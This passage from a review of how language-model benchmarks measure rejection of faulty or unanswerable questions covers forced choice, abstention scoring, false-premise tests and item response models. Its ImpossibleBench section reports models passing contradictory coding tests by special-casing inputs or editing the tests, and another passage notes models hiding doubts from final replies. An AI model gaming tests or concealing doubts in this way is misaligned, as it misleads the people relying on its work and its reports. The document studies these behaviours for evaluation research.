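| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 99% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, tuned | 53% | 16% | 16% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 99% | 92% | 94.5% | 100% |
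| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction-tuned | 30% | 12% | 42.5% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, after human-feedback training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A one-sentence hint raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rejection rate from almost zero to 99%. The hint can't have taught the model to add, so its score without the hint reflects its tendency to follow instructions more than its ability to do arithmetic.

Two further tests support this reading. In one, Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers with nouns such as "elephant" and "dolphin". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one, which cannot have been a calculation error. In the other, both options were unsafe advice, such as mixing bleach with ammonia. With nothing added to the prompt, GPT-4o rejected both options on 88% of these questions but on none of the sums. It could evidently disregard the instruction "Respond solely with A or B" in some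 cases, though its safety training may explain why it did so here.

The exact figures are less reliable. Each sum appeared in two orders, which gives 110 replies for the single-digit sums and 200 for each harder set. The row for the instruction-tuned DeepSeekMath contains both 42.5%, which is impossible with 110 replies, and 86.4%, which is impossible with 200, so the table seems to mix difficulty levels. The results also changed a great deal after the first version. *When All Options Are Wrong* (Góral and Wiśnios, 2024), which was that version, reported that Llama 3.1 70B rejected 25% of the sums with the hint, while the published figure is 86%.

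Small changes in wording also had large effects. When Góral and colleagues averaged over six ways of saying "Respond solely with A or B", Llama 3.1 405B's rate rose from 42.5% to 80.2%. When they dropped that line, one model rejected 95% of the sums after "You must choose exactly one option" and only 39% after the hint, the opposite of what the wording implies. Evaluators can't assume that a more permissive-sounding instruction will produce more rejections.

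The hint was also never included in questions that had a right option, so nobody knows how often it would have led a model to reject a correct sum.

### Base models and tuned models

Góral and colleagues found that base models usually rejected more of the sums than versions tuned to follow requests or give answers people prefer. They suggest that such training can make a model less likely to question a task.

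This is plausible as an account of obedience but has a problem as an account of judgement, because a base model that ignores "Respond solely with A or B" and writes out the sum gets full credit. In one example, the base version of Qwen2-Math calculated 59 + 63 and wrote that 122 was not among the options, which is a real rejection, but it then invented more questions and answered them. A model that follows instructions this loosely will score well on any test that rewards disobeying an instruction.

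DeepSeekMath is also a clear exception. Instruction tuning cut its rejection rate from 92% to 12% with nothing added to the prompt, but after training on feedback the rate was 100%. Tuning therefore doesn't have to reduce rejection, and its effect probably depends on what the training rewards.

Góral and colleagues suspect that human raters pass their own habit of compliance on to models. They checked 50 mathematical examples from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between pairs of replies, and found that raters had preferred a wrong answer in over 40% of them. This doesn't show that the raters' choices affected the models in the table.

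### Fifty people and three impossible sums

The same researchers recruited 50 people through social media and gave them a quiz of 30 sums, three of which had no right option. The questions said "Choose either A or B", but people typed their replies, so they could object. On average, they got 26.5 of the 27 ordinary sums right and, according to both versions of the paper, identified 2.02 of the three with no right option.

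That last average can't be right, because both versions also report that 14 people identified none of the three and 15 missed only one. Even if the other 21 people identified all three, the average would be (15 × 2 + 21 × 3) / 50 = 1.86.

If the counts are correct, eight people had perfect scores on everything, which leaves 13 who identified at least one impossible sum. The average number identified must then lie between 1.34 and 1.86 out of three, so people rejected between 45% and 62% of the impossible sums while getting 98% of the ordinary ones right. The claim that over 80% of people "struggled" with the impossible sums is too strong, because it seems to count everyone except the eight with perfect scores, including anyone who spotted all three and got an ordinary sum wrong.

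Everyone who took the quiz was told to choose an answer, so the results can't distinguish people who missed the problem from people who noticed it and complied. The sum is so easy that someone who typed "A" may well have noticed the problem and complied anyway.

### When people know that the answer may be missing

Luna and Martín-Luengo (2017), in *Using the regulation of accuracy to study performance*, told people in advance that a question might have no right option. In the first of two experiments, 68 students in Turkey watched a silent film clip of a bank robbery and answered 28 questions about it, each with five options. They were to imagine that the questioner was a policeman who didn't know what had happened, so his options would only sometimes include the right answer. Half the questions had no right option. The second experiment used a different crime, with 51 people in Portugal.

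Everyone had to pick an option and rate their confidence in it, and could later withhold the answer. People who were certain they knew the right answer and that it wasn't listed could also write it in.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote in an answer, right option missing | 16% | 14% |
| Wrote in an answer, right option present | 4% | 2% |
| Drop in confidence when it was missing (standard deviations) | 0.76 | 0.77 |

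People also withheld more answers when the right option was missing, so they did respond to its absence, though more often with doubt than with outright rejection. Many had little chance of noticing that it was missing, because they picked the right option only about half the time even when it was present.

People also couldn't fully rely on doubt to identify questions with no correct option. In the first experiment, they chose to report 361 single answers that they had given with complete confidence, and 102 of these were to questions on which every option was wrong.

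The drop in confidence may understate what people noticed, because Luna and Martín-Luengo removed every question on which someone had written in an answer. Their experiments also can't measure the warning's effect, since everybody received it.

### Three instructions compared

Kim and Jung varied the warning for language models. They kept the 4 points for a right answer and 0 for the reply ABSTAIN, changed the penalty for a wrong answer, and continued the prompt in one of three ways:

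- Abstaining is allowed, and the model should maximise its expected score.
- "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN."
- "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN."

The table gives forced-choice rates on mathematics questions that each model had reliably solved before the correct option was removed. Only the last instruction was tested with all three penalties.

| Model | Maximise score, penalty 1 | If unsure, penalty 1 | If none correct, penalty 0.5 | If none correct, penalty 1 | If none correct, penalty 2 |
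|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.2% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.8% | 27.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.5% | 13.6% | 12.1% |

Telling models that all the choices might be wrong lowered every model's rate by 8 to 30 points compared with the scoring rule alone. Telling them to abstain if unsure helped three models and made the other three slightly or clearly worse. That makes sense on questions a model can solve. A model that has calculated 122 and sees only 117 and 123 as choices isn't unsure of the sum, so an instruction about uncertainty doesn't obviously apply.

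Kim and Jung offered ABSTAIN only when the right option was missing, so the false-rejection rate is unknown and the comparison doesn't show that the explicit instruction improved judgement. A greater readiness to reject could account for part of the improvement. Putting the same instruction on both versions of every question would fix this. The instruction would no longer give the answer away, because the model would still have to work out which questions it applies to. An evaluator could run the matched pairs twice, with and without the instruction, and report hit and false-rejection rates for each run.

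### When a guess pays

The threshold for answering, met earlier as τ, follows from the points on offer. If a right answer earns r, a wrong one loses c and abstaining earns nothing, a test-taker whose best option has probability p of being marked right should choose it when

$$p > \frac{c}{r+c}$$

With r = 4, the penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 give thresholds of 0.11, 0.20 and 0.33. The lowest threshold equals the chance of guessing correctly among nine options when one of them is right. Under the 0.5 penalty, a model that guesses at random on such a question therefore loses nothing on average.

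Kim and Jung describe abstaining as the choice that maximises the score when the right option is missing. That is true for the evaluator, who knows it is missing, but the model has only its own probabilities. If it assigns a 25% probability to one option being the examiner's intended answer, and the penalty is 1, choosing that option is worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points on average. The promised 4 points make this gamble attractive even though no listed option can earn them. Kim and Jung reasonably kept the promise so that the prompt wouldn't reveal that the right option was missing, but as a result some forced choices may be good bets given the information the model had.

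On the network question, GPT-5-mini worked out 3 and then chose 6 as "the intended answer", which could be a bet on what the examiner would accept. The prompt also said to abstain if no choice was correct, and by the model's own working 6 was incorrect. The scoring rule rewards guessing the accepted answer, which on a faulty question can differ from the true answer the instruction calls for. A prompt should therefore state which of the two the model should give.

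The thresholds also explain why changing the penalty might have little effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 should change a perfectly rational model's reply only if the model's confidence lies between 0.11 and 0.33. If a model's confidence is usually close to 0 or 1, it will rarely fall in that range. The observed differences of at most 1.5 points are therefore compatible both with a model that weighs the penalty carefully and with one that ignores it. All of those runs also included the explicit instruction, which further reduced the effect the penalty could have.

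A more informative experiment would omit the explicit instruction and use penalties of 0.4, 4 and 36, which give thresholds of 0.09, 0.50 and 0.90.

### Raising the penalty to 100

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, covered that wider range with a test called RiskEval. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100, so the threshold ranged from 0.09 to 0.99. They gave ten models ordinary questions from three benchmarks and asked for either an answer or ABSTAIN, along with a stated confidence. These tests measure abstention rather than rejection, since the questions generally have answers.

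Abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose. The table covers penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Scores are divided by 1 plus the penalty, so the worst possible score is close to −1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Actual score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
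| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. Their results on this exam support only the second claim. Every model scored below 0, the score for always abstaining, and would still have done so if it had used its stated confidence to decide when to abstain. The stated confidence was therefore far too high.

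GPT-5-nano's results on the science questions in GPQA Diamond are better evidence. The model's stated confidence was within about nine points of its accuracy on average. Given that confidence, abstaining was the better choice almost every time at high penalties, but only 0.5% of the model's decisions were consistent with this.

The prompt may be part of the problem, because the instruction to "provide your best answer" came just after the explanation of the penalty. This instruction is a milder form of "Respond solely with A or B". Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence and abstain if it was too low made almost no difference, but this second prompt still included the request for a best answer, so the conflict remained.

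Moon's experiment with small models suggests the same. Models seem to respond much more to being told what they may say than to a number that implies what they should do. An evaluator who needs a particular trade-off between errors and abstentions would do better to collect each model's confidence and apply the threshold afterwards. In RiskEval, this raised scores on both hard benchmarks.

### Does ordinary marking teach models to guess?

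Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this is a major reason models still state falsehoods confidently, since developers train and select models to do well on such benchmarks.

Ordinary accuracy ranks a model that always guesses above a similar one that admits when it doesn't know. Suppose both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions, and the first guesses right on 6 of the other 30. Accuracy gives the guesser 76 and the other model 70. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser's 24 errors reduce its score to 52, while the other model still scores 70.

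The proposed remedy is to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests for false statements can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues restate this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

In RiskEval, models that read about a penalty went on answering anyway. This doesn't necessarily rebut the argument, which concerns incentives during development. A model developed under ordinary marking could easily learn to answer regardless of what the prompt says about penalties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues take their results as a sign that current training and leaderboards don't produce models that respond to risk. RiskEval does count against the hope that printing a new scoring rule in the prompt will fix existing models.

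A direct test would train the same model under different rewards. The training experiment by Ren and colleagues came close. Their model stayed good at flagging missing information only when it was rewarded for doing so. This supports the claim that rewards matter, but an experiment on one small model can't show how much of the guessing by large commercial systems comes from benchmarks.

### Credit for rejecting or only no penalty

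If abstaining scores 0, an expert who rejects every option gets the same score as a novice who abstains, even when wrong answers are penalised. On a test made up only of items with no valid answer, as in Kim and Jung's experiment, 0 is also the highest possible score.

The alternative is to treat "none of these is right" as an answer that scores r when true and loses c when false, while "I don't know" remains a separate reply that scores 0. Let v be the test-taker's probability that no option is right, and p the probability that the most likely option is right. Rejecting all the options has an expected score of v(r + c) − c, so it is the best choice when v is above both p and the same threshold as before, c/(r + c).

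The table uses r = 4 and c = 1 on a question with nine options.

| Test-taker | p | v | Best reply if abstaining earns 0 | Best reply if rejection earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that nothing is right | 0.01 | 0.98 | Abstain (0) | Reject (+3.9) |
| Thinks that probably nothing is right | 0.30 | 0.60 | Choose an option (+0.5) | Reject (+2.0) |
| Has no idea | 0.12 | 0.10 | Abstain (0) | Say "I don't know" (0) |

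When abstention is scored neutrally, the test-taker in the middle row can expect a higher score from picking an option that is probably wrong than from abstaining. Giving credit for rejection removes that incentive and gives the first and last test-takers different scores.

The scoring rule also rewards blind rejection if the penalty is too small. A program that rejects everything gains points on average when the share of items without a valid answer exceeds c/(r + c), which is only 20% with these values. On matched pairs, where the share is half, it would average 1.5 points per item. Setting c equal to r lowers that average to zero. An expert who never rejects an item would then also average zero, while a test-taker with perfect judgement would still score r on every item.

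## Questions with a false premise and no options

When a multiple-choice question has no valid answer, the test-taker can check each option against what they know, and "none of the above", if it is listed, shows that they can reject the others. An open question such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" provides neither aid. The test-taker has to notice the false premise unprompted, and then someone has to read the reply and decide whether they did.

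### People miss false premises too

Psychologists studied this failure long before language models existed. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. About four in five answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. The error depends on how closely the wrong name resembles the right one, and few people make it if the question names Nixon.

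Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked them how old the captain was. Seventy-six answered by combining the two numbers in the problem.

These failures may have different causes. People who say "two" probably overlooked the name and answered a question about Noah. Gourabathina and colleagues describe similar mistakes by language models in the same way. The pupils may have found the captain problem odd but assumed that anything a teacher sets has an answer.

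In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) asked 126 adults to label questions "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable". Participants recognised the unanswerable questions more often than chance, though less reliably than the answerable ones, and spent about as long on each kind.

Two features of the study probably inflated people's performance. Everyone saw examples of both kinds of question first, so they knew what to look for. The researchers also dropped the 43 participants who failed an attention check, and careless readers are the most likely to miss a false premise, such as Moses having an ark. The results therefore show how well attentive people judge a question when asked to, but are little evidence of how often people notice a fault unprompted.

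### Making the questions and checking that they are faulty

The most direct method is to write a false premise into an otherwise sensible question. *Won't Get Fooled Again* introduced FalseQA, a collection of 2,365 such human-written questions, each with an explanation of the error and a corrected version. Having to explain the error is a useful check on the writer, and the corrected version can serve as a control.

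Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, picked faulty questions from existing datasets by hand, then searched other datasets for sound questions of similar meaning and length. They paired the question about tigers' eggs with one about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. "How many eggs do turtles lay?" would be a closer match and leave less room for the wording to give away which question is faulty.

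Premises invented for a test can be sillier than the mistakes people really make. CREPE avoids this by using questions that people asked on Reddit, about a quarter of which contain a false assumption. Annotators identified these assumptions with the help of popular replies on the forum, and some of their decisions are debatable.

CREPE's false premises are hard for models to notice. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of the 120 that Wagner tried. When told to look for false assumptions, it challenged 74%. Qwen2.5-7B, given the same instruction, challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so its objections didn't help distinguish between them. Wagner got better results by adding the instruction only when a classifier flagged a question based on the model's internal state. Llama then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound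 questions, which raised its d′ from 0.47 to 0.88.

Another method is to ask about something that doesn't exist. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 62,000 names by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" from "nuclear chemistry". They kept only names with no exact match in 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, much of it from the web. They asked models whether each thing exists, and separately asked questions that presuppose it does. The table shows how often five models failed to abstain on invented terms.

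| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Where does it come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B almost never said an invented term existed when asked directly, yet it gave a place of origin for nearly three-quarters of them. Ignorance can't easily explain that gap, since the model had the same knowledge both times. Its figures cover only the replies it finished.

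The low rates in the table need a control as well. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented names, including Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real names. Part of these models' success may therefore come from a general tendency to abstain.

Absence from a large collection of text is also weaker evidence of a false premise than a known falsehood is. Something real may be missing from the collection or newer than it, and some invented phrases have an obvious meaning. For example, one of the terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so explaining the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole is sensible, but the scoring counts that explanation as a hallucination.

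Mathematics allows firmer checks. QuestBench, which Tsvilodub and colleagues used, removes one necessary fact from school word problems. A checker can confirm that such a problem has no determinate answer by filling the gap in two ways that fit the text but lead to different results. If Anna has five apples and Ben has some, the total could be six or seven. For a contradictory problem, the checker can derive the contradiction.

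Research mathematics is harder to check, but its problems can contain flaws that nobody planted. For *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) commissioned new problems from mathematicians and kept 99 that had failed quality control because they were contradictory, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. A model earned credit only for diagnosing the flaw. The best of 11 models, GLM-5, did so in 49.5% of attempts, and GPT-5 in 43.1%. Stronger models now exist. GLM-5 found the flaw at least once in three tries on 73.7% of the problems, so it often missed flaws that it was able to find. Skill at finding flaws evidently doesn't rise with skill at solving problems, since GLM-5 solved only 9.6% of the benchmark's sound research problems, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.4% but diagnosed flaws in only 41.4% of attempts.

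### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

AbstentionBench, the 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. It covers six situations:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question has a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background information leaves out something necessary;
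- the user's intention is unclear.

Only the false-premise questions, which come from four of the datasets, are strictly rejection items, so an overall score mostly reflects other reasons for abstaining.

The benchmark's best-known finding is that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining. The table compares models before and after such training.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
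|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, built from it | 80% | 43% |
| Tülu 3 8B, before reinforcement learning | 74% | 53% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 75% | 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B, before reinforcement learning | 79% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 70B, after reinforcement learning | 79% | 66% |

The 24% average drop that Kirichenko and colleagues report comes from the first two pairs, which lost 20 and 28 percentage points. The reasoning models in both pairs had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. In the two Tülu pairs, the last stage of training rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check, and scores fell by only one or two points after that stage. The large losses may therefore come more from the examples those two models imitated than from reasoning itself.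 OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 69% for GPT-4o.

The evaluation procedure may have added to the drop. After s1.1 finished reasoning, the evaluators appended "Final Answer:" to its text, which prompts the model to answer much as "Respond solely with A or B" does.

Reasoning models also seem to notice more faults than they report. Kirichenko and colleagues found doubts in the models' written reasoning that were missing from the final reply, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reaches a similar conclusion about unsolvable mathematics problems. A user who reads only the final reply gets the same result as if the model had missed the fault, but the remedy would be different.

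### Results from 2026

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested seven newer reasoning models on 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, and told the models that information might be missing. All seven still did worse at abstaining than at answering. The versions of these models without reasoning training, as a group, did better at abstaining. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning.

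The researchers next trained four models with a reward that penalised reasoning past that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the models may partly have learned the benchmarks' peculiarities.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, avoided that problem by training only on mathematics and testing on AbstentionBench afterwards. In their scheme a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and falling back on "I don't know" earns an amount c in between, which sets the threshold for answering. Simply maximising this reward could produce a model that always fell back, so they maximised a different quantity:

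$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

Here p_S is the chance of a right answer and p_E the chance of a wrong one. As p_S approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which strongly pushes a model that has almost stopped answering to answer again. On a set of hard competition problems, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 points.

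On AbstentionBench, the model's average F1 for abstaining rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. A standard model of the same size, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored 0.590. Arora and colleagues present this as a hint that the behaviour generalises beyond mathematics, but the number is weak evidence of judgement. A program that abstains on everything catches every unanswerable question, so its F1 can be high too. If a fraction π of the questions is unanswerable, it scores

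$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

When half the questions are unanswerable, a model that abstains on all of them gets an F1 of 0.667, almost the same as the trained model's best result. This comparison is rough because the proportion varies across AbstentionBench's datasets. Still, F1 would rise with more cautious prompts even if they only made the model abstain more readily, without making it better at recognising unanswerable questions.

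Giving models a search tool has mixed effects. Across the nine models that Xie and colleagues tested, search lowered correct abstention on false-premise questions from 69.6% to 60.7% but raised accuracy on the matching questions with sound premises from 50.8% to 65.3%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 83.4% to 33.7% on abstention, and without it the average drop is about four points instead of nine. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped commercial chatbots with invented names, probably because finding nothing suggests that the name is made up. A question about tigers and eggs gives no such clue, because a search returns many pages about tigers.

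*BullshitBench* (petergpt, 2026), created by Peter Gostev, contains 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Some mention plausible frameworks that don't exist, and others apply a real mechanism where it makes no sense. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, a partial challenge or accepted nonsense. In May 2026, a chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

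According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models generally accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time until the second half of 2025, when new Claude models began to push back on more than 70% of them. Every prompt in the set is nonsense, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the change is better judgement.

### Marking the replies

Suppose that three models answer the question about how many eggs tigers lay.

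| Reply | Avoids a direct answer | Identifies the false premise | Gives a true correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Yes | No | No |
| "Tigers don't lay eggs. They carry their young in a pouch, like kangaroos." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Tigers don't lay eggs. They give birth to live cubs." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AbstentionBench's rubric gives all three replies the same credit because the judge (the language model that marks replies) is told that accuracy doesn't matter. But the second reply would mislead a child doing homework. Scoring the three columns separately takes little extra work and distinguishes these cases.

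Replies that challenge a false premise or abstain can still contain false information, often enough to matter. In Wagner's experiment, an automatic check against CREPE's own corrections confirmed only 53% of Llama 3.1 8B's challenges to false premises. Some of the rest may have been good corrections worded differently, but others were new errors stated confidently. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that abstained on invented names and found false information in 11 of them.

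Evaluators need a separate rule for partial challenges, such as a reply that tigers don't normally lay eggs but that a typical clutch would be two to four. BullshitBench gives such replies a middle grade, which is reasonable provided that the evaluator also publishes the number of replies in each grade. An average score can't distinguish a model that partly objects to every prompt from one that clearly objects to half and accepts the rest.

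The people who build these tests usually leave the marking to a language model and check a sample by hand. In Kirichenko and colleagues' sample, the judge matched the human verdict on 88% of replies. It recognised 83% of the true abstentions, and its other published figures imply that it wrongly saw an abstention in about 9% of the remaining replies. Errors of that size shrink the differences between models. If s is the first rate and f the second, the true abstention rate is

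$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{s - f}$$

The observed rates of 66% for Llama 3.3 70B and 46% for the reasoning model built from it would become 77% and 50%, widening the gap from 20 points to 27. This assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models, which nobody has shown.

The same judge also received a label stating whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label could be wrong. A judge that relied on the label would decide doubtful cases in the model's favour, on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Hiding the label would remove this risk.

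High agreement between model judges does not show that they agree with people. Xie and colleagues found that three model judges agreed with one another on 92.3% of abstention verdicts, but that their judge's decisions matched human ones only 84% of the time. The models may make the same mistakes. Jung and Gonen used a stricter test with four annotators and 120 replies, and found that their judge agreed with the other annotators at least as often as any one person did. All of these checks concern whether a reply abstained, and none measures how well a judge can tell a true correction from a false one, which is harder because the judge needs to know the facts.

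Gourabathina and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a model has missed a false premise, without relying on its final reply. They give the model's reasoning, without the question, to a language model and ask it to reconstruct the question. If a question about tigers' eggs is reconstructed as "How many cubs do tigers have?", the tested model has probably answered a different question from the one asked. The method beat the best of five alternatives in 33 of 36 comparisons, though only three of the nine datasets contained unanswerable questions.

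### Programming tasks with no honest solution

Longer tasks can also rest on a false premise. A programmer may receive a specification and tests that contradict it, so that no program can satisfy both. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such conflicts by editing the tests in existing coding benchmarks. For example, if the specification describes a function that adds two numbers, an edited test might pass only if the function returns 6 for 2 and 3.

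When a coding test contradicts the specification, a model can pass only by breaking the specification, for example by writing a special case for the tested input or by changing the test. Passing is therefore evidence of cheating, and nobody has to interpret free text to score it. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set, which used real software projects and tests with slightly altered expected values.

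Failing the tests is much weaker evidence of honesty. A model may fail because it saw the contradiction and followed the specification, or because it couldn't write the program. These two failures correspond to rejection and ignorance on a multiple-choice item, and passing corresponds to a forced choice. The best response is to report the contradiction, so an evaluator should count such reports separately and include tasks with sound tests to measure false alarms. On another set of tasks, an explicit way to hand the task back to a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from about half to about a tenth.

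Arora and colleagues' training also worked on a longer task, the puzzle game Minesweeper, where a model could stop early to avoid hitting a mine. Rewarding safe but incomplete games raised the share of games it completed from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut losses from 17.0% to 6.0%. But these puzzles had solutions, so the model learned when to give up. Given a contradictory specification, it would have to say that nobody could succeed.

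### Does rejecting options predict rejecting premises?

There is little direct evidence on how the format affects results, because evaluators have mostly used different questions for the multiple-choice and open-ended formats. GPT-5 rejected 88% of the mathematics questions from which Kim and Jung had removed the right option, but diagnosed only 43% of the ill-posed research problems in *Soohak*. The *Soohak* problems were far harder, so the format may have had little to do with the difference.

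The invented names offer a closer comparison, although neither form of the question has options. Asking whether a thing exists offers rejection as a possible answer, as "none of the above" does, while asking what it means does not. If the two abilities went together, the models that did best on one form should also do best on the other. Across the 11 model settings for which Jung and Gonen published both results, the rank correlation calculated from their figures is only 0.25 for invented terms and 0.34 for invented events, works and places. With so few settings, the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong, but GPT-OSS-20B's results on the two forms were far apart.

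A better experiment would put the same false premise into both formats. A model could answer "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" once with a list of years and "none of the above", and once, in a separate conversation, with no options. The matching question with a true premise would ask about Marie Curie, who did win two. If d′ in one format predicted d′ in the other across many models, the cheaper multiple-choice test could replace the open one. Otherwise, a developer who cares about how a model behaves in conversation would have to test with open questions and pay for the marking.

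## Item response models for items that call for rejection

Hit rates and accuracies count every item equally, so a test-taker given harder items looks worse than one given easier items. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, avoids this by estimating each test-taker's ability and each item's properties together. Unlike a simple count, it can also help determine whether recognising that no answer fits is an ability in its own right or just subject knowledge.

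### One curve for each item

The Rasch model, the simplest of the family, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

$$P = F(\theta - b), \qquad F(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

When θ equals b, the chance of a correct response is 50%, and when θ is one unit higher, it is 73%. A larger b means a harder item, unlike the classical difficulty p, which is higher for easier items.

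The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which makes the curve steeper or flatter:

$$P = F\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Under both models, a weak enough test-taker almost never succeeds, which is wrong for multiple choice because anyone can guess. The three-parameter model therefore adds a floor, c:

$$P = c + (1-c)\,F\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

A floor near 0.25 is reasonable for an ordinary four-option item. When "none of the above" (NOTA) is the key, the floor is g, the chance that someone who knows nothing will choose NOTA, which can take almost any value from 0 to 1. When NOTA is a distractor, the floor is (1 − g)/3. The table shows the chance of success on an item with b = 0 and, in every row except the first, a = 2.

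| Model | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Two-parameter | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Three-parameter, c = 0.25 | 26% | 63% | 99% |
| NOTA as key, guesser avoids NOTA (c = 0.05) | 7% | 53% | 98% |
| NOTA as key, guesser favours NOTA (c = 0.60) | 61% | 80% | 99% |

The last two rows describe the same item answered by different kinds of people. A single fitted floor averages over these groups, so it changes with the mix of test-takers even if the item stays the same.

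*Guessing*, a chapter on Rasch measurement, makes this objection to every guessing floor. It argues that guessing is a property of people rather than items, and that some people guess more than others. It also cites a study in which 40% of the floor estimates failed to converge, even with 1,593 test-takers. Instead, when a person's answers suggest lucky guesses, it proposes ignoring the items on which that person would do better by guessing than by trying. With m options, these are the items whose difficulty exceeds the person's ability by more than log(m − 1), or about 1.4 with five options.

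That rule assumes even guessing, so it doesn't work for NOTA-keyed items. For someone who blindly chooses NOTA 60% of the time, the same reasoning would mean discarding every item whose difficulty is above their ability minus 0.4, including some they have a better than even chance of solving.

### One curve for each option

The models so far only use whether an answer was right. Bock's nominal response model, from 1972, gives each option k its own curve:

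$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(\alpha_k\theta+\gamma_k)}{\sum_{h=1}^{m}\exp(\alpha_h\theta+\gamma_h)}$$

The slope α determines whether an option gains or loses appeal as ability rises, and the intercept γ is its appeal at θ = 0. Only differences between options matter, so by convention the slopes sum to zero, as do the intercepts.

As ability falls, the option with the lowest slope eventually attracts everyone, although people who know nothing have no reason to agree on one option. Thissen and Steinberg's multiple-choice model, from 1984, corrects this with a hidden "don't know" category, numbered 0. Its members spread themselves over the visible options in shares w that add up to 1:

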